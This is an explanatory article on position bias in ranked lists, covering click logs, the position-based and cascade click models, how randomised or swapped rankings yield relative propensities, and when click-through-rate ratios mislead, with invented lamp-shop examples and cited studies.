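# Position bias in click logs: why higher-ranked items get more clicks and how click-through ratios measure it

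## What a click log records and what it leaves out

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list on how often people click it, when the item and the query stay the same. Web search engines, online shops and recommendation services all present ordered lists, and items near the top get most of the clicks. *Predicting Clicks* (Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, 2007), a Microsoft study of search advertising, reported that the chance of a click falls by as much as 90% with display position. Part of such a fall occurs because ranking systems try to put better items first, and those items would attract more clicks anywhere on the page. Position bias accounts for the rest, and the usual way to measure it is to compare how often people click the same item at different places in the list.

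The comparison uses a click log, which records each item a system showed, the query or user it was shown for, its place in the list, and whether anyone clicked it. Here is an invented example from a lamp shop.

| Page view | Query | Item | Rank | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | desk lamp | Lamp A | 1 | yes |
| 1 | desk lamp | Lamp B | 2 | no |
| 1 | desk lamp | Lamp C | 3 | no |
| 2 | desk lamp | Lamp B | 1 | yes |
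| 2 | desk lamp | Lamp A | 2 | no |

Each row is an impression, which is one showing of one item at one rank. Rank 1 is the top of the page, and a "lower" rank is further down. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, and an analyst can compute it for an item, a rank, or an item at a rank. Lamp A has two impressions and one click, so its CTR is 0.5. Rank 1 has two impressions and two clicks, so its CTR is 1. Lamp A's CTR is 1 at rank 1 and 0 at rank 2. Measurements of position bias rely mainly on the CTR of an item at a rank, because only that figure lets an analyst compare ranks while keeping the item fixed.

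Five rows are too few to estimate a click-through rate (CTR) reliably, because a precise estimate takes many impressions. Richardson and colleagues calculated that an ad with a true CTR of 5% must be shown 1,000 times before we can be 85% confident that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true rate.

Real logs have the same form on a much larger scale. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used a public log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The log includes the query, the text and rank of each result, the clicks, and some other behaviour, such as how long users stayed on a page. In the cleaned portion they analysed, sessions averaged about eight results and 0.69 clicks, or 0.084 clicks per impression, and 46.6% of sessions had at least one click.

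Using a click log properly requires knowing what its owner counts as an impression and how it records rank. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, a help page for website owners, an ordinary search result generally counts as an impression once it is on the current page of results, even if the user never scrolls down to it. In a carousel or an endlessly scrolling feed, the item must typically come into view first. A log that leaves out items the user never scrolled to has already removed some of the effect of position, so its CTRs at lower ranks will be higher for that reason alone. As for rank, Google gives every link in a carousel the same position, and it reports to site owners an average position over many searches, which can't be used to recover the rank at which a particular click happened.

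### What a click means, and what a missing click means

Users decide whether to click based on the title, picture, price or few lines of text shown in the list, and they find out afterwards whether the item was any good, so a click does not show that they liked it. *User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010) therefore separates perceived relevance, which is the probability of a click once the user has looked at the result, from post-click relevance, which is whether the user was satisfied afterwards. An inaccurate summary can make a poor page look attractive. A result can also attract few clicks but satisfy the users who do click. For example, only a few of the people who search for "yahoo" want the site's question-and-answer service, but it is the perfect result for them.

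In the study of position bias, "relevance" means perceived relevance, the probability that a user who has looked at an item clicks it. This can differ from the ratings that human judges give to search results. On the Baidu log, Hager and colleagues found that correcting for position reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently improve the ranking as measured by expert ratings.

A missing click is harder to interpret than a click. The user may have looked at Lamp C, in the third row, and decided against it, or may never have reached rank 3. The log has the same "no" in both cases because it does not record examination, which means the user looking at the item. Richardson and colleagues note that a user who clicked an ad must have seen it, while a user who didn't click may or may not have seen it. At Baidu's rate of 0.084 clicks per impression, about 92 of every 100 impressions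 are ambiguous in this way.

### The position-based model

To get any further, an analyst has to assume something about how looking and clicking fit together. The simplest assumption in wide use is the position-based model:

P(click) = p_k × r

Here p_k is the examination probability at rank k, and r is the relevance of the item for the query. In a recommendation list, where there may be no query, information about the user or the page replaces it. The formula assumes that users click only on items they have looked at, and that whether they look at an item depends only on its rank, not on the item itself or its neighbours. It also assumes that once users have looked at an item, its rank does not affect whether they click.

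Suppose half of all users look at rank 3, and 40% of those who see a certain lamp there click it. The lamp's CTR at rank 3 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If only a quarter of users look at rank 3 but 80% of them click the lamp, its CTR is still 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Over 1,000 impressions, the two cases produce these counts:

| | p = 0.5, r = 0.4 | p = 0.25, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked and clicked | 200 | 200 |
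| Looked and did not click | 300 | 50 |
| Did not look | 500 | 750 |

The log contains only the 200 clicks and the 800 impressions without a click. An unremarkable lamp in a fairly visible position and an excellent lamp in a position few shoppers look at could both produce this record. If the shop only ever shows the lamp at rank 3, it cannot find out which explanation is correct.

The idea of splitting a click in this way came from advertising. Richardson and colleagues wanted to predict the CTR of new ads. To compare ads fairly, they separated the probability that a user sees an ad from the probability that a user who has seen it clicks, using assumptions they called simplifications. They also suggested measuring the relative chance of being seen at each position by showing users the same ad at several positions. Srikant and colleagues credit them with proposing what the field now calls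 the examination hypothesis, and credit Craswell and Taylor (2008) with formalising it the following year. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor altered the order of results at a major search engine and compared several explanations of the clicks that followed. Simple models of position fitted poorly, and the best account of the early ranks was a cascade, in which users read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, still build on the position-based model, and say it has lasted because it is both simple and effective.

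### Why only relative propensities can be recovered

Showing an item at more than one rank helps a great deal, but no amount of click data can determine the overall scale of the examination probabilities and relevances. Suppose the examination probabilities at ranks 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.2, and two lamps have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. Under the position-based model, the more relevant lamp has click probabilities of 0.24 at rank 1 and 0.12 at rank 2, and the other lamp has 0.12 and 0.06. Doubling both examination probabilities, to 0.8 and 0.4, and halving both relevances, to 0.3 and 0.15, leaves all four click probabilities unchanged.

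The factor need not be two. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, point out that multiplying every relevance by some number n and every examination probability by 1/n leaves the product unchanged. The absolute values are therefore not identifiable, meaning that more than one value fits the data and more data of the same kind will not narrow the choice to one. The only limit is that probabilities cannot exceed 1. In the example, the better lamp's CTR is 0.24 at rank 1, so the share of users who look there could be anything from 24% to 100%.

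The rescaling does not change the ratio between ranks. Rank 2 gets half as many looks as rank 1 whether the probabilities for ranks 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.8 and 0.4. This ratio, p_k/p_1, is the relative propensity of rank k, and the relative propensities for all ranks make up the position-bias curve. The curve starts at 1 by definition, so that value does not show that everyone looks at the top item.

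Relevance is likewise known only up to a common factor. This does little harm to ranking, because a lamp that is twice as relevant as another is still twice as relevant after any rescaling, so their order does not change.

The same ambiguity arises when the model adds its terms instead of multiplying them. Many companies use a version that adds a number for the rank to a number for the item and then converts the sum into a probability. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that adding a constant to every rank's number and subtracting it from every item's number leaves all predicted click probabilities unchanged. The usual remedy is again to take rank 1 as the reference, here by setting its number to zero.

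All of this assumes that items move between ranks. If every item stays at one rank, each rank can have its own scaling factor, and the log doesn't determine the ratios either.

### How raw clicks reinforce an old ranking

Measuring position bias matters because companies use click logs to build the next version of their ranking. The ranker that ordered the items in the log, called the logging ranker, also determined which items were most visible. A new ranker trained on these clicks without a correction for position will treat the extra clicks that items got from being placed higher as a sign that the items are better.

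Two equally good lamps are enough to show it. Let both have a relevance of 0.5, and let users look at rank 1 with probability 0.8 and at rank 2 with probability 0.4, so that either lamp has a CTR of 0.4 on top and 0.2 below. The shop's first ranker orders the two more or less at random and happens to put Lamp A on top in 550 of 1,000 searches. After each round of 1,000 searches, the shop puts whichever lamp has more clicks on top. Leaving chance variation in the clicks aside, the result is this:

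| Round | Searches with A on top | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's share of all clicks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 310 | 290 | 52% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 59% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 62% |

A small accident in the first round becomes a fixed order in the second, and from then on every search adds to the apparent evidence that A is the better lamp. The relative propensities, 1 for rank 1 and 0.5 for rank 2, are enough to undo the error. Counting each impression at rank 2 as half an impression gives A 550 + 225 = 775 impressions in the first round and B 450 + 275 = 725. The corrected rates are 310/775 and 290/725, and both come to 0.4. (Inverse propensity weighting, the standard correction when training a ranker, adjusts the clicks instead of the impressions.)

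A list sorted by number of clicks tends to settle into a fixed order. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) studies processes in which being ahead brings faster gains, with click-sorted lists as one application. It proves that under this condition the order will, with probability 1, eventually stop changing. Between two equally good items, early luck can decide which one stays on top.

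A less relevant item can also get the higher CTR if it is ranked higher. If A's relevance drops to 0.3 and it stays at rank 1, its CTR is 0.24, still above the 0.2 that the better lamp gets at rank 2. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) describes the same outcome for rankers driven by popularity, which can promote lower-quality items at the expense of better ones even when users care only about quality and rank.

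Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging Neural Click Prediction Models to Pay Attention to Position*, reproduced the loop at Amazon with simulated clicks on 1,000 items. They fitted a model, let it assign the items to five page positions, and generated new clicks from that arrangement. A model trained on the new clicks without position information gave higher scores to items that had been placed higher, even among items of equal true worth. A flexible neural network still made some of this error when it was given the position.

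The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), a paper on that site's recommendations, reports harm from training on logs that the previous model had shaped. To fix this, the site showed a random sample of candidates in random order for a small share of requests and trained new models on those clicks alone. The new models performed better despite having far less data. Position was probably only part of the problem, because the previous model had also determined which items appeared at all.

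Breaking the loop may help customers see a wider range of products without increasing clicks. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) added position to the training of a ranking model at the fashion retailer Zalando and tested it on live traffic for several weeks. Customer engagement and financial results did not change statistically significantly. But the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, and interactions spread over more of the catalogue, giving products the old ranking had hidden a better chance of being seen.

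## Why higher-ranked items get more clicks

The top item in a list gets more clicks than the items below it for four main reasons. The ranker usually puts a better item there. Fewer users look at items further down the page. Users who find something good stop reading. And some users click the top item because the system ranked it first, which researchers call trust bias. The last three reasons are effects of position, because each would reduce an item's clicks if it were moved down the list, even though its quality would stay the same.

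Swapping the ranks of two items shows how the four reasons differ. Suppose 60% of the shoppers who look at Lamp A think it is worth clicking, compared with 30% for Lamp B. The table gives each lamp's CTR at both ranks when only one of the reasons applies.

| Only this applies | A at rank 1 | A at rank 2 | B at rank 1 | B at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the lamps | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
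| Fewer looks further down | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Stopping after a click | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Trust in the order | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

In the row for fewer looks, every shopper looks at rank 1 and half also look at rank 2. In the row for stopping, every shopper looks at rank 1, and those who don't click there go on to rank 2. In the row for trust, every shopper looks at both lamps, and a fifth of those who would otherwise pass over a lamp click it if it is at rank 1.

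If only quality affects clicks, each lamp keeps its CTR when it moves. If fewer people look at rank 2, both lamps lose the same share of their clicks by moving down, here half. If shoppers stop after their first click, Lamp A loses 30% of its clicks and Lamp B loses 60%, because most shoppers click A before they reach B. If shoppers trust the ranking, A loses 12% and B loses 32%, because more shoppers have doubts about B and the top rank can persuade more of them to click.

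Either stopping or trust could therefore explain a log in which B loses a larger share than A. To find out which is responsible, researchers have recorded where people look, and moved results around to see whether an item's clicks depend on what is above it.

### What people look at before they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell undergraduates as they answered ten questions using Google, writing their own queries. Half of the questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and half for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The researchers counted a result as viewed if a student's gaze rested on it, which takes about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Thirty-four students took part in the first phase, and 29 produced usable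 eye-tracking records.

The students viewed the first two results almost equally often, but their first click was on the top result far more often than on the second. Views fell faster below rank 2. Only five or six results fit on the screen without scrolling, and the results from rank 6 down each got about the same small amount of attention. Once a student started scrolling, rank seemed to matter less.

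A result at rank 7 may therefore get fewer clicks than one at rank 2 because it gets fewer looks, but this explains little of the gap in clicks between ranks 1 and 2. Google's first result may have been better than its second, or the students may have favoured it because it was first.

To separate these explanations, the researchers changed the order of the results for some students. Twenty-two more students did the same tasks in a second phase, and 16 produced usable records. Six of them saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse order. A server between the students and Google made the changes. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything. Judges who had not taken part then ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. The next table shows the number of results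 pages on which a student clicked one of the top two results but not the other.

| Judges preferred | Normal: top only | Normal: second only | Swapped: top only | Swapped: second only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result shown first | 19 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| The result shown second | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Neither | 9 | 1 | 11 | 3 |

Even when the judges preferred the second result, the students clicked the top one more often, by 5 to 2 on normal pages and 10 to 7 on swapped ones. If the students had chosen by content alone, the second result would have won in these cases about as heavily as the top result did when the judges preferred the top one. Where the judges had no preference, the top result got 20 clicks and the second got 4 across both conditions.

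Differences in quality could produce the lopsided click counts without any effect of position. On a normal Google page, the first result might be much better than the second when it is better, and only slightly worse when it is worse. The swapped pages guard against this explanation by moving Google's first result into second place, so large differences in quality should more often favour the lower result. The students still favoured the top result on these pages.

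These counts are small. In the journal version of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tested whether students picked the judges' favourite equally often in both places. If they did, a gap as large as the one on the normal pages (19 to 1 against 2 to 5) would turn up about 3 times in 1,000, and the swapped pages gave the same figure. But the test treats each page as a separate observation, and a handful of students produced all of them, so a student who habitually clicks the top result is counted repeatedly. The counts are good evidence that position changed what people clicked but poor evidence of how much, since one click going the other way would have turned 5 to 2 into 4 to 3.

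The evidence that position affects clicks is stronger than the evidence that trust does. The 2005 paper concluded that users place substantial trust in the search engine's judgement. By 2007 the researchers concluded only that position substantially influences the decision to click, and they offered trust as a conjecture. Their gaze records support the more cautious conclusion. In the first phase, students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the top one. The tracker missed some looks, since it recorded no look at the top result before 9% of the clicks on it. Even so, many students clicked the top result before reading the second. They stopped at the first acceptable result rather than comparing two and deferring to Google's ranking.

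Content also affected which results the students clicked. The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 on normal pages and 4.03 on reversed ones. On a page of ten results, the average would have stayed at 2.66 if clicks depended only on position and risen to 8.34 if they depended only on content. The actual increase was about a quarter of that difference. The students also looked further down the reversed pages and clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

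Users also clicked less relevant results when the order was reversed. Joachims and colleagues ranked each page's results by judged relevance, with 1 as the most relevant, and the average clicked result ranked 2.10 on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed ones. A mediocre result can apparently attract a click because its neighbours near the top are poor. The position-based model can't account for this effect because it gives each item a fixed relevance for a query.

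Later eye-tracking work supports the idea that users miss relevant results mainly because they don't look at them. In *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, Abualsaud and Smucker followed desktop and phone users from when they entered a query until they clicked a result or rewrote the query. Users who rewrote the query had typically not looked at a relevant result. In a thesis on the same subject, Abualsaud adds that users who do see a relevant result are very likely to click it. So when a user doesn't click a good result, the most likely reason is that they never looked at it, though this doesn't explain why they stopped reading.

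### Stopping at the first good result

The cascade model gives one answer. It assumes that a user starts at the top and considers one result at a time. If the result seems worth clicking, the user clicks it and leaves for good. If not, the user moves to the next one. To click the result at rank 3, a user must have rejected those at ranks 1 and 2, so the click probability at rank i is

P(click at rank i) = r_i × (1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_{i−1})

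where r_i is the relevance of the result at rank i. Take three lamps with relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, in that order. The top lamp gets a click in 60% of searches. The next gets one in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, and the third in 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 14%. Now replace the top lamp with a poor one of relevance 0.1. The lamp at rank 2 rises to 27% and the one at rank 3 to 31.5%, although neither has changed or moved.

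The formula has no parameter for rank. A lower-ranked result gets fewer clicks only because more results are above it, and the size of the drop depends on how good those results are.

In their experiment with reordered search results, Craswell and Taylor compared this model with three rival hypotheses:

- Position has no effect, and people respond to the result alone.
- Some users click whatever is at rank 1, and the rest choose by content.
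- Attention decays down the page, as in the position-based model.

The comparison also included a logistic regression, the additive version of the position-based model. The cascade model best fitted clicks at the early ranks, while the two simple models of position bias fitted poorly.

A habit of clicking rank 1 can't explain much on its own, because it doesn't account for the clicks a result loses when it moves from rank 2 to rank 3. Attention that decays with rank is also an incomplete explanation, because clicks on a result depend on the quality of the results above it. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives the example of a relevant page at rank 3, which will get very few clicks if the two pages above it are excellent and many if they are irrelevant. A model with one examination probability for rank 3 can only average the two cases,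 so it will be wrong about both.

The cascade model also makes predictions that could easily fail when two items swap ranks. Suppose Lamp A gets a CTR of 0.6 at rank 1 and Lamp B gets 0.12 at rank 2. Under the cascade, A's relevance must be 0.6 and B's must be 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. After the swap, B should get a CTR of 0.3 at rank 1 and A should get 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 at rank 2. The cascade has nothing left to adjust, whereas the position-based model lets an analyst tune an examination probability for each rank to the data, so a good fit from the cascade is more impressive.

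The cascade model performs less well further down the page. In *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, Guo, Liu and Wang (2009) attribute this mostly to its assumption that a user who clicks never returns to the results. They examined 8.8 million search sessions from July 2008, all with at least one click. In the half they used for testing, sessions averaged 1.139 clicks, rising to 1.310 for the rarest queries, but the cascade allows only one click per session. The tenth and last result was also the final click of a session more often than the eighth or ninth. They suspect that people read differently once they have scrolled to the bottom. A smooth decay of attention would not produce that rise either.

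They fix this by letting users in the model return to the results after a click, with a probability that depends on the rank of the clicked result. According to this model, people read further down the page for rare queries than for common ones. People may also read further down recommendation lists, because someone browsing suggestions often has no single target, so one good item gives them less reason to stop than it would in a search for a particular website.

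Chapelle and Zhang changed the cascade in two ways. In their model, a user who clicks may find the page disappointing and continue down the list, and a user who is not yet satisfied may give up at any point. They tested it on 58 million sessions from the British market by predicting a page's CTR at rank 1 from sessions in which it appeared at other ranks. Their model did better than both the plain cascade and the position-based models. The predictions were most accurate when they set the probability that an unsatisfied user continues to the next result at 0.9. At that rate, about 39% of users (0.9^9) would reach rank 10 if no earlier result satisfied them. In this model, attention fades slowly by itself, and much of the rest of the decline occurs because users stop after finding good results near the top.

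Chapelle and Zhang use the same reasoning to explain why clicks fall off faster when people are looking for a particular site. The top result for such a query is usually excellent, so few users need to read on. The model does not need a separate curve for these queries.

The cascade model describes when users stop better than it describes how their eyes move. Only about 3% of Chapelle and Zhang's sessions contained clicks out of top-to-bottom order, but this is weaker evidence of steady downward reading than it seems, because a session with a single click can't be out of order. The eye-tracking study found that students read from top to bottom on average, but they viewed the first two results within their first two or three fixations and then took a while to reach the third. Before clicking a result, they had also looked at the one just below it about half the time. This doesn't fit a strict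 cascade, in which users decide whether to click each result before looking at the next.

It also matters that Craswell and Taylor moved results between ranks, because a model can predict the clicks in an ordinary log well and still be wrong about why they happen. Guo and colleagues also fitted a model with no position effect, in which each result has its own CTR. It fitted their log nearly as well as the model with stopping, which improved the likelihood of a session by only about 7%. This is probably because most results in such a log stay at or near one rank, so each result's own CTR already includes the effect of its position.

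Whether users' attention decays with rank or they stop partway down the list affects the measurement of position bias. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020) found that propensities estimated with the position-based model are inaccurate when users follow the cascade model.

### Randomly ordered hotels

A web search often ends with one click, but a traveller choosing a hotel may open several pages and then has to decide whether to pay, so researchers can study whether rank affects the purchase as well as the click. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used an experiment at the travel agent Expedia in which randomly chosen users saw hotels in random order and the rest saw them in Expedia's usual order. The data cover 166,036 searches, about a third of them with the random order.

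When hotels are listed in random order, those at the top are no better on average than those further down, so quality can't explain why they get more clicks. Hotels lower on the list still got fewer clicks. Ursu compared hotels at different ranks with those at rank 21 and below, after controlling for price, stars, reviews, location and other features.

| Rank | CTR above that of ranks 21 and below, in percentage points |
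|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6.2 |
| 6–10 | 2.7 |
| 11–15 | 1.4 |
| 16–20 | 0.8 |

These differences are large, given that the average hotel was clicked in about 4.4% of impressions. Most of the decline comes near the top of the list, but it continues well past the tenth position, where a page of ten web results would end.

When hotels were listed in random order, those near the top sold more rooms only because more people clicked on them. Rank did not affect whether people booked after clicking. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated difference between ranks 1 to 5 and ranks 21 and below was 0.01 percentage points. The standard error was 0.28, so a real difference of more than about 0.6 points is unlikely.

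In Expedia's usual order, by contrast, the share of clicks that ended in a booking also fell with rank. The results from the random order suggest this was because Expedia had given higher positions to the hotels people were more likely to book. Someone with only the log from the usual order might conclude that a high position persuades people to book.

The flat booking rate is some evidence against trust as the reason top hotels get more clicks. If users had clicked top hotels merely because Expedia put them first, the extra clicks would have gone to hotels they liked less, and a smaller share of clicks at the top should have led to bookings. This does not rule trust out, because users who trust the order enough to click may also trust it enough to book, which could offset the drop.

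Ursu tried to separate trust from effort more directly. In most searches, Expedia reserves ranks 5, 11, 17 and 23 for advertisements that offer an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an advertisement takes rank 5, the fifth hotel moves down to rank 6, but the same four hotels are still ahead of it. Users who judge quality from the order have no reason to think less of the fifth hotel, though they must go further to reach it. Users clicked it less often when the advertisement was there, and Ursu concluded that rank affects clicks by changing the effort of searching, not by changing what people expect to find. The test is not conclusive, since a discount offer might also distract people or take clicks that the next hotel would have received.

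Ursu also expressed the effect in money, as the cost to a user of moving one place down the list. The average was $2.64 in the dissertation and $1.92 in the published version, *The Power of Rankings* (2018). Earlier estimates for hotels, made without random ordering, ran as high as $35. Differences in method may explain part of that gap, but an estimate from an ordinary log will be too high if the effect of the top hotels' quality is counted as an effect of their position.

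The data Expedia released include only searches with at least one click, so people who read the list and left are missing. The data also overrepresent searches that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this changes the total numbers of clicks and bookings but not the comparison between ranks. That is reasonable for the broad pattern, though the exact curve may not hold for users who clicked nothing.

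The Expedia and Google findings can both be true. A student who has already looked at the first two results needs almost no extra effort to consider the second, so effort can't explain much of a preference for the first. Ursu's estimates cover lists with a median length of 31 hotels, which take real effort to go through. Hotel lists also show prices, stars and review scores, which give people more information than a web snippet does, so they may rely less on the order. Trust in the ranking may matter mostly for the first few results, and effort for the rest of the list.

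Hotels do not all gain equally from a high position. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, another study of hotel search, found that a low position hurts higher-class hotels more, and that hotels with poorer customer ratings are more likely to benefit from a top position. The gain for poorly rated hotels is what we would expect from trust or early stopping, both of which made rank 1 worth proportionally more to the weaker lamp in the earlier example. The larger loss for higher-class hotels needs another explanation, perhaps only that attractive hotels have more clicks to lose.

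## When a ratio of click-through rates measures position bias

Ursu could compare hotels at different ranks directly because some users saw the hotels in random order. In an ordinary log, the same comparison mixes the effect of rank with the effect of item quality.

The simplest estimate of the relative propensity p_k/p_1 is the raw ratio, which is the CTR of all impressions at rank k divided by the CTR of all impressions at rank 1. The position-based model shows exactly what this ratio measures. Each impression at rank k has a click probability of p_k × r, where r is the relevance of the item shown. Since p_k is the same for all of them, the expected CTR at rank k is p_k × R_k, where R_k is the mean relevance of the impressions at that rank. Dividing by the same expression for rank 1 gives

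CTR_k / CTR_1 = (p_k / p_1) × (R_k / R_1)

The factor R_k/R_1 reflects which items the ranker put at the two ranks, not position bias. A good ranker makes R_k smaller than R_1, so the raw click-through ratio is too small and the position-bias curve looks too steep.

Suppose every shopper looks at rank 1 and half look at rank 2. When the shop's ranker orders the lamps, those at rank 1 have a mean relevance of 0.4 and those at rank 2 have a mean relevance of 0.2. The table compares the ranker's order with a random order of the same lamps.

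| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 2 / rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination probability | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean relevance, ranker's order | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| CTR, ranker's order | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Mean relevance, random order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| CTR, random order | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The raw ratio is 0.25 when the true value is 0.5. With the lamps in random order, the ratio is correct.

Correcting clicks with the raw ratio would remove real differences between items, because it counts the whole drop in clicks as position bias, including any part caused by the ranker putting better items higher. If the shop divides the CTR at rank 2 by 0.25, it gets 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, the same as at rank 1, and concludes that the lamps at the two ranks are equally good on average. This happens with any log, because dividing CTR_k by CTR_k/CTR_1 always gives CTR_1.

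The raw ratio can also understate position bias, because a list sorted by date or price may have weaker items at the top. If the mean relevances were 0.2 at rank 1 and 0.4 at rank 2, both CTRs would be 0.2, and the raw ratio would be 1, as if there were no position bias. But if the analyst is confident that the items at rank 1 are at least as relevant on average as those at rank k, the raw ratio is still useful as a lower limit on p_k/p_1.

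Companies still use the raw ratio. In the Amazon paper *Learning to Rank in the Position Based Model with Bandit Feedback*, Beyza, Ernst and colleagues (2020) call the click-through rate (CTR) per position a common heuristic and warn that it can suffer from the same bias as a ranker trained on uncorrected clicks. At LinkedIn, Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, use the ratio for data with randomised positions and note that it will be too low without randomisation. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) checked the ratio against an experiment that swapped neighbouring results in Google Drive's search. The raw CTR curve was further from the experimental curve than both other estimates they tried.

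### Why random assignment removes relevance from the ratio

Suppose an item is randomly placed at rank 1 or rank k in each search. We can then derive the expected CTR at rank k in four steps, where E denotes an average.

| Expected CTR at rank k | Reason |
|---|---|
| = E[P(click), given rank k] | The expected share of impressions with a click is the average click probability |
| = E[p_k × r, given rank k] | The position-based model |
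| = p_k × E[r, given rank k] | p_k is the same for every impression at rank k |
| = p_k × E[r] | Chance chose the rank, so the items at rank k are as relevant on average as all the items in the experiment |

The same steps give p_1 × E[r] for rank 1. Dividing one by the other,

(p_k × E[r]) / (p_1 × E[r]) = p_k / p_1

The mean relevance cancels out of the ratio, so we don't need to know it. It only has to be above zero, because items that nobody would click produce no clicks to compare.

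Agarwal and colleagues derive this result for experiments that swap the item at rank 1 with the item at rank k. The swap can happen in any fixed share of searches, as long as the chance of a swap does not depend on the items. If the system swapped mostly when the two items looked equally good, the items that stayed at rank 1 would no longer be comparable to those that moved.

The same argument can be made with a single item. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, compare a result's click probability at its usual rank with its click probability after it swaps places with another result. A user who has looked at the result is equally likely to click it at either rank, so the ratio of the two click probabilities equals the ratio of the examination probabilities. Their swaps all involve one chosen "landmark" rank, which need not be rank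 1. If the landmark is rank 3, dividing p_k/p_3 by p_1/p_3 gives p_k/p_1, where p_k is the probability that a user examines rank k.

The ratio can also be correct without random assignment if the same items appear at both ranks. Aslanyan and Porwal (2019), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, prove this for eBay, where listings often change rank on their own. If each item in a set appears once at rank 1 and once at rank k, the expected number of clicks is p_1 times the sum of the items' relevances at rank 1, and p_k times the same sum at rank k. Dividing the second by the first cancels the sum and leaves p_k/p_1.

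When items appear more often at one rank than at the other, adding up all the clicks causes the same error as before. In this example, Lamp A has a relevance of 0.4 and Lamp B has 0.2, and the examination probabilities are again 1 and 0.5.

| | Impressions at rank 1 | Clicks at rank 1 | Impressions at rank 2 | Clicks at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 900 | 360 | 100 | 20 |
| Lamp B | 100 | 20 | 900 | 90 |
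| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 1,000 | 110 |

Both lamps appear at both ranks, but most impressions at rank 1 are of the better lamp and most at rank 2 are of the weaker one. Dividing total clicks by total impressions gives CTRs of 0.38 at rank 1 and 0.11 at rank 2. Their ratio, 0.29, reflects the difference between the lamps as well as the effect of position. Computing each lamp's CTR at each rank before adding corrects for the uneven split of impressions. The sums are 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 at rank 1 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 at rank 2, and their ratio is 0.5.

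It is also important to add up the items' clicks at each rank before taking the ratio. Averaging separate ratios for each item means dividing by zero whenever an item got no clicks at rank 1. Even when every item has some clicks at rank 1, chance variation in the denominator pushes the average up. Suppose an item should get 100 clicks at rank 1 and 50 at rank 2, but the count at rank 1 is equally likely to be 80 or 120. The possible ratios are 0.63 and 0.42, which average 0.52 instead of 0.5. As Aslanyan and Porwal note, the proof concerns the ratio of expected clicks, which is not generally the same as the expected ratio. The difference shrinks as the counts grow.

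### What the ratio assumes

The ratio of CTRs equals p_k/p_1 if six conditions hold:

- The items at the two ranks have the same mean relevance.
- An item's relevance does not change with its rank.
- Whether users look at an item depends only on its rank.
- Changes in the neighbouring items do not affect clicks on the item.
- The impressions at both ranks come from the same mix of users and the same period.
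- The log records every impression, at the right rank.

Randomising ranks within the same traffic meets the conditions that relevance, the mix of users and the period be the same across ranks. The other four conditions depend on how people behave and how the log works, and they can fail even in a perfectly randomised experiment.

The ranker's ordinary order breaks the condition of equal relevance, as in the first lamp example. Comparing an item with itself can also break it if the item has changed in the meantime. If a lamp drops from $60 to $40 on the day it moves from rank 8 to rank 2, it gains clicks from both changes, so the ratio overstates the effect of rank. Aslanyan and Porwal therefore compared eBay listings only within the same day and at the same price. They left out auctions, whose appeal depends heavily on the current bid and the time left. They counted two queries as the same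 only if the keywords, the category and any filters for features such as colour or size all matched.

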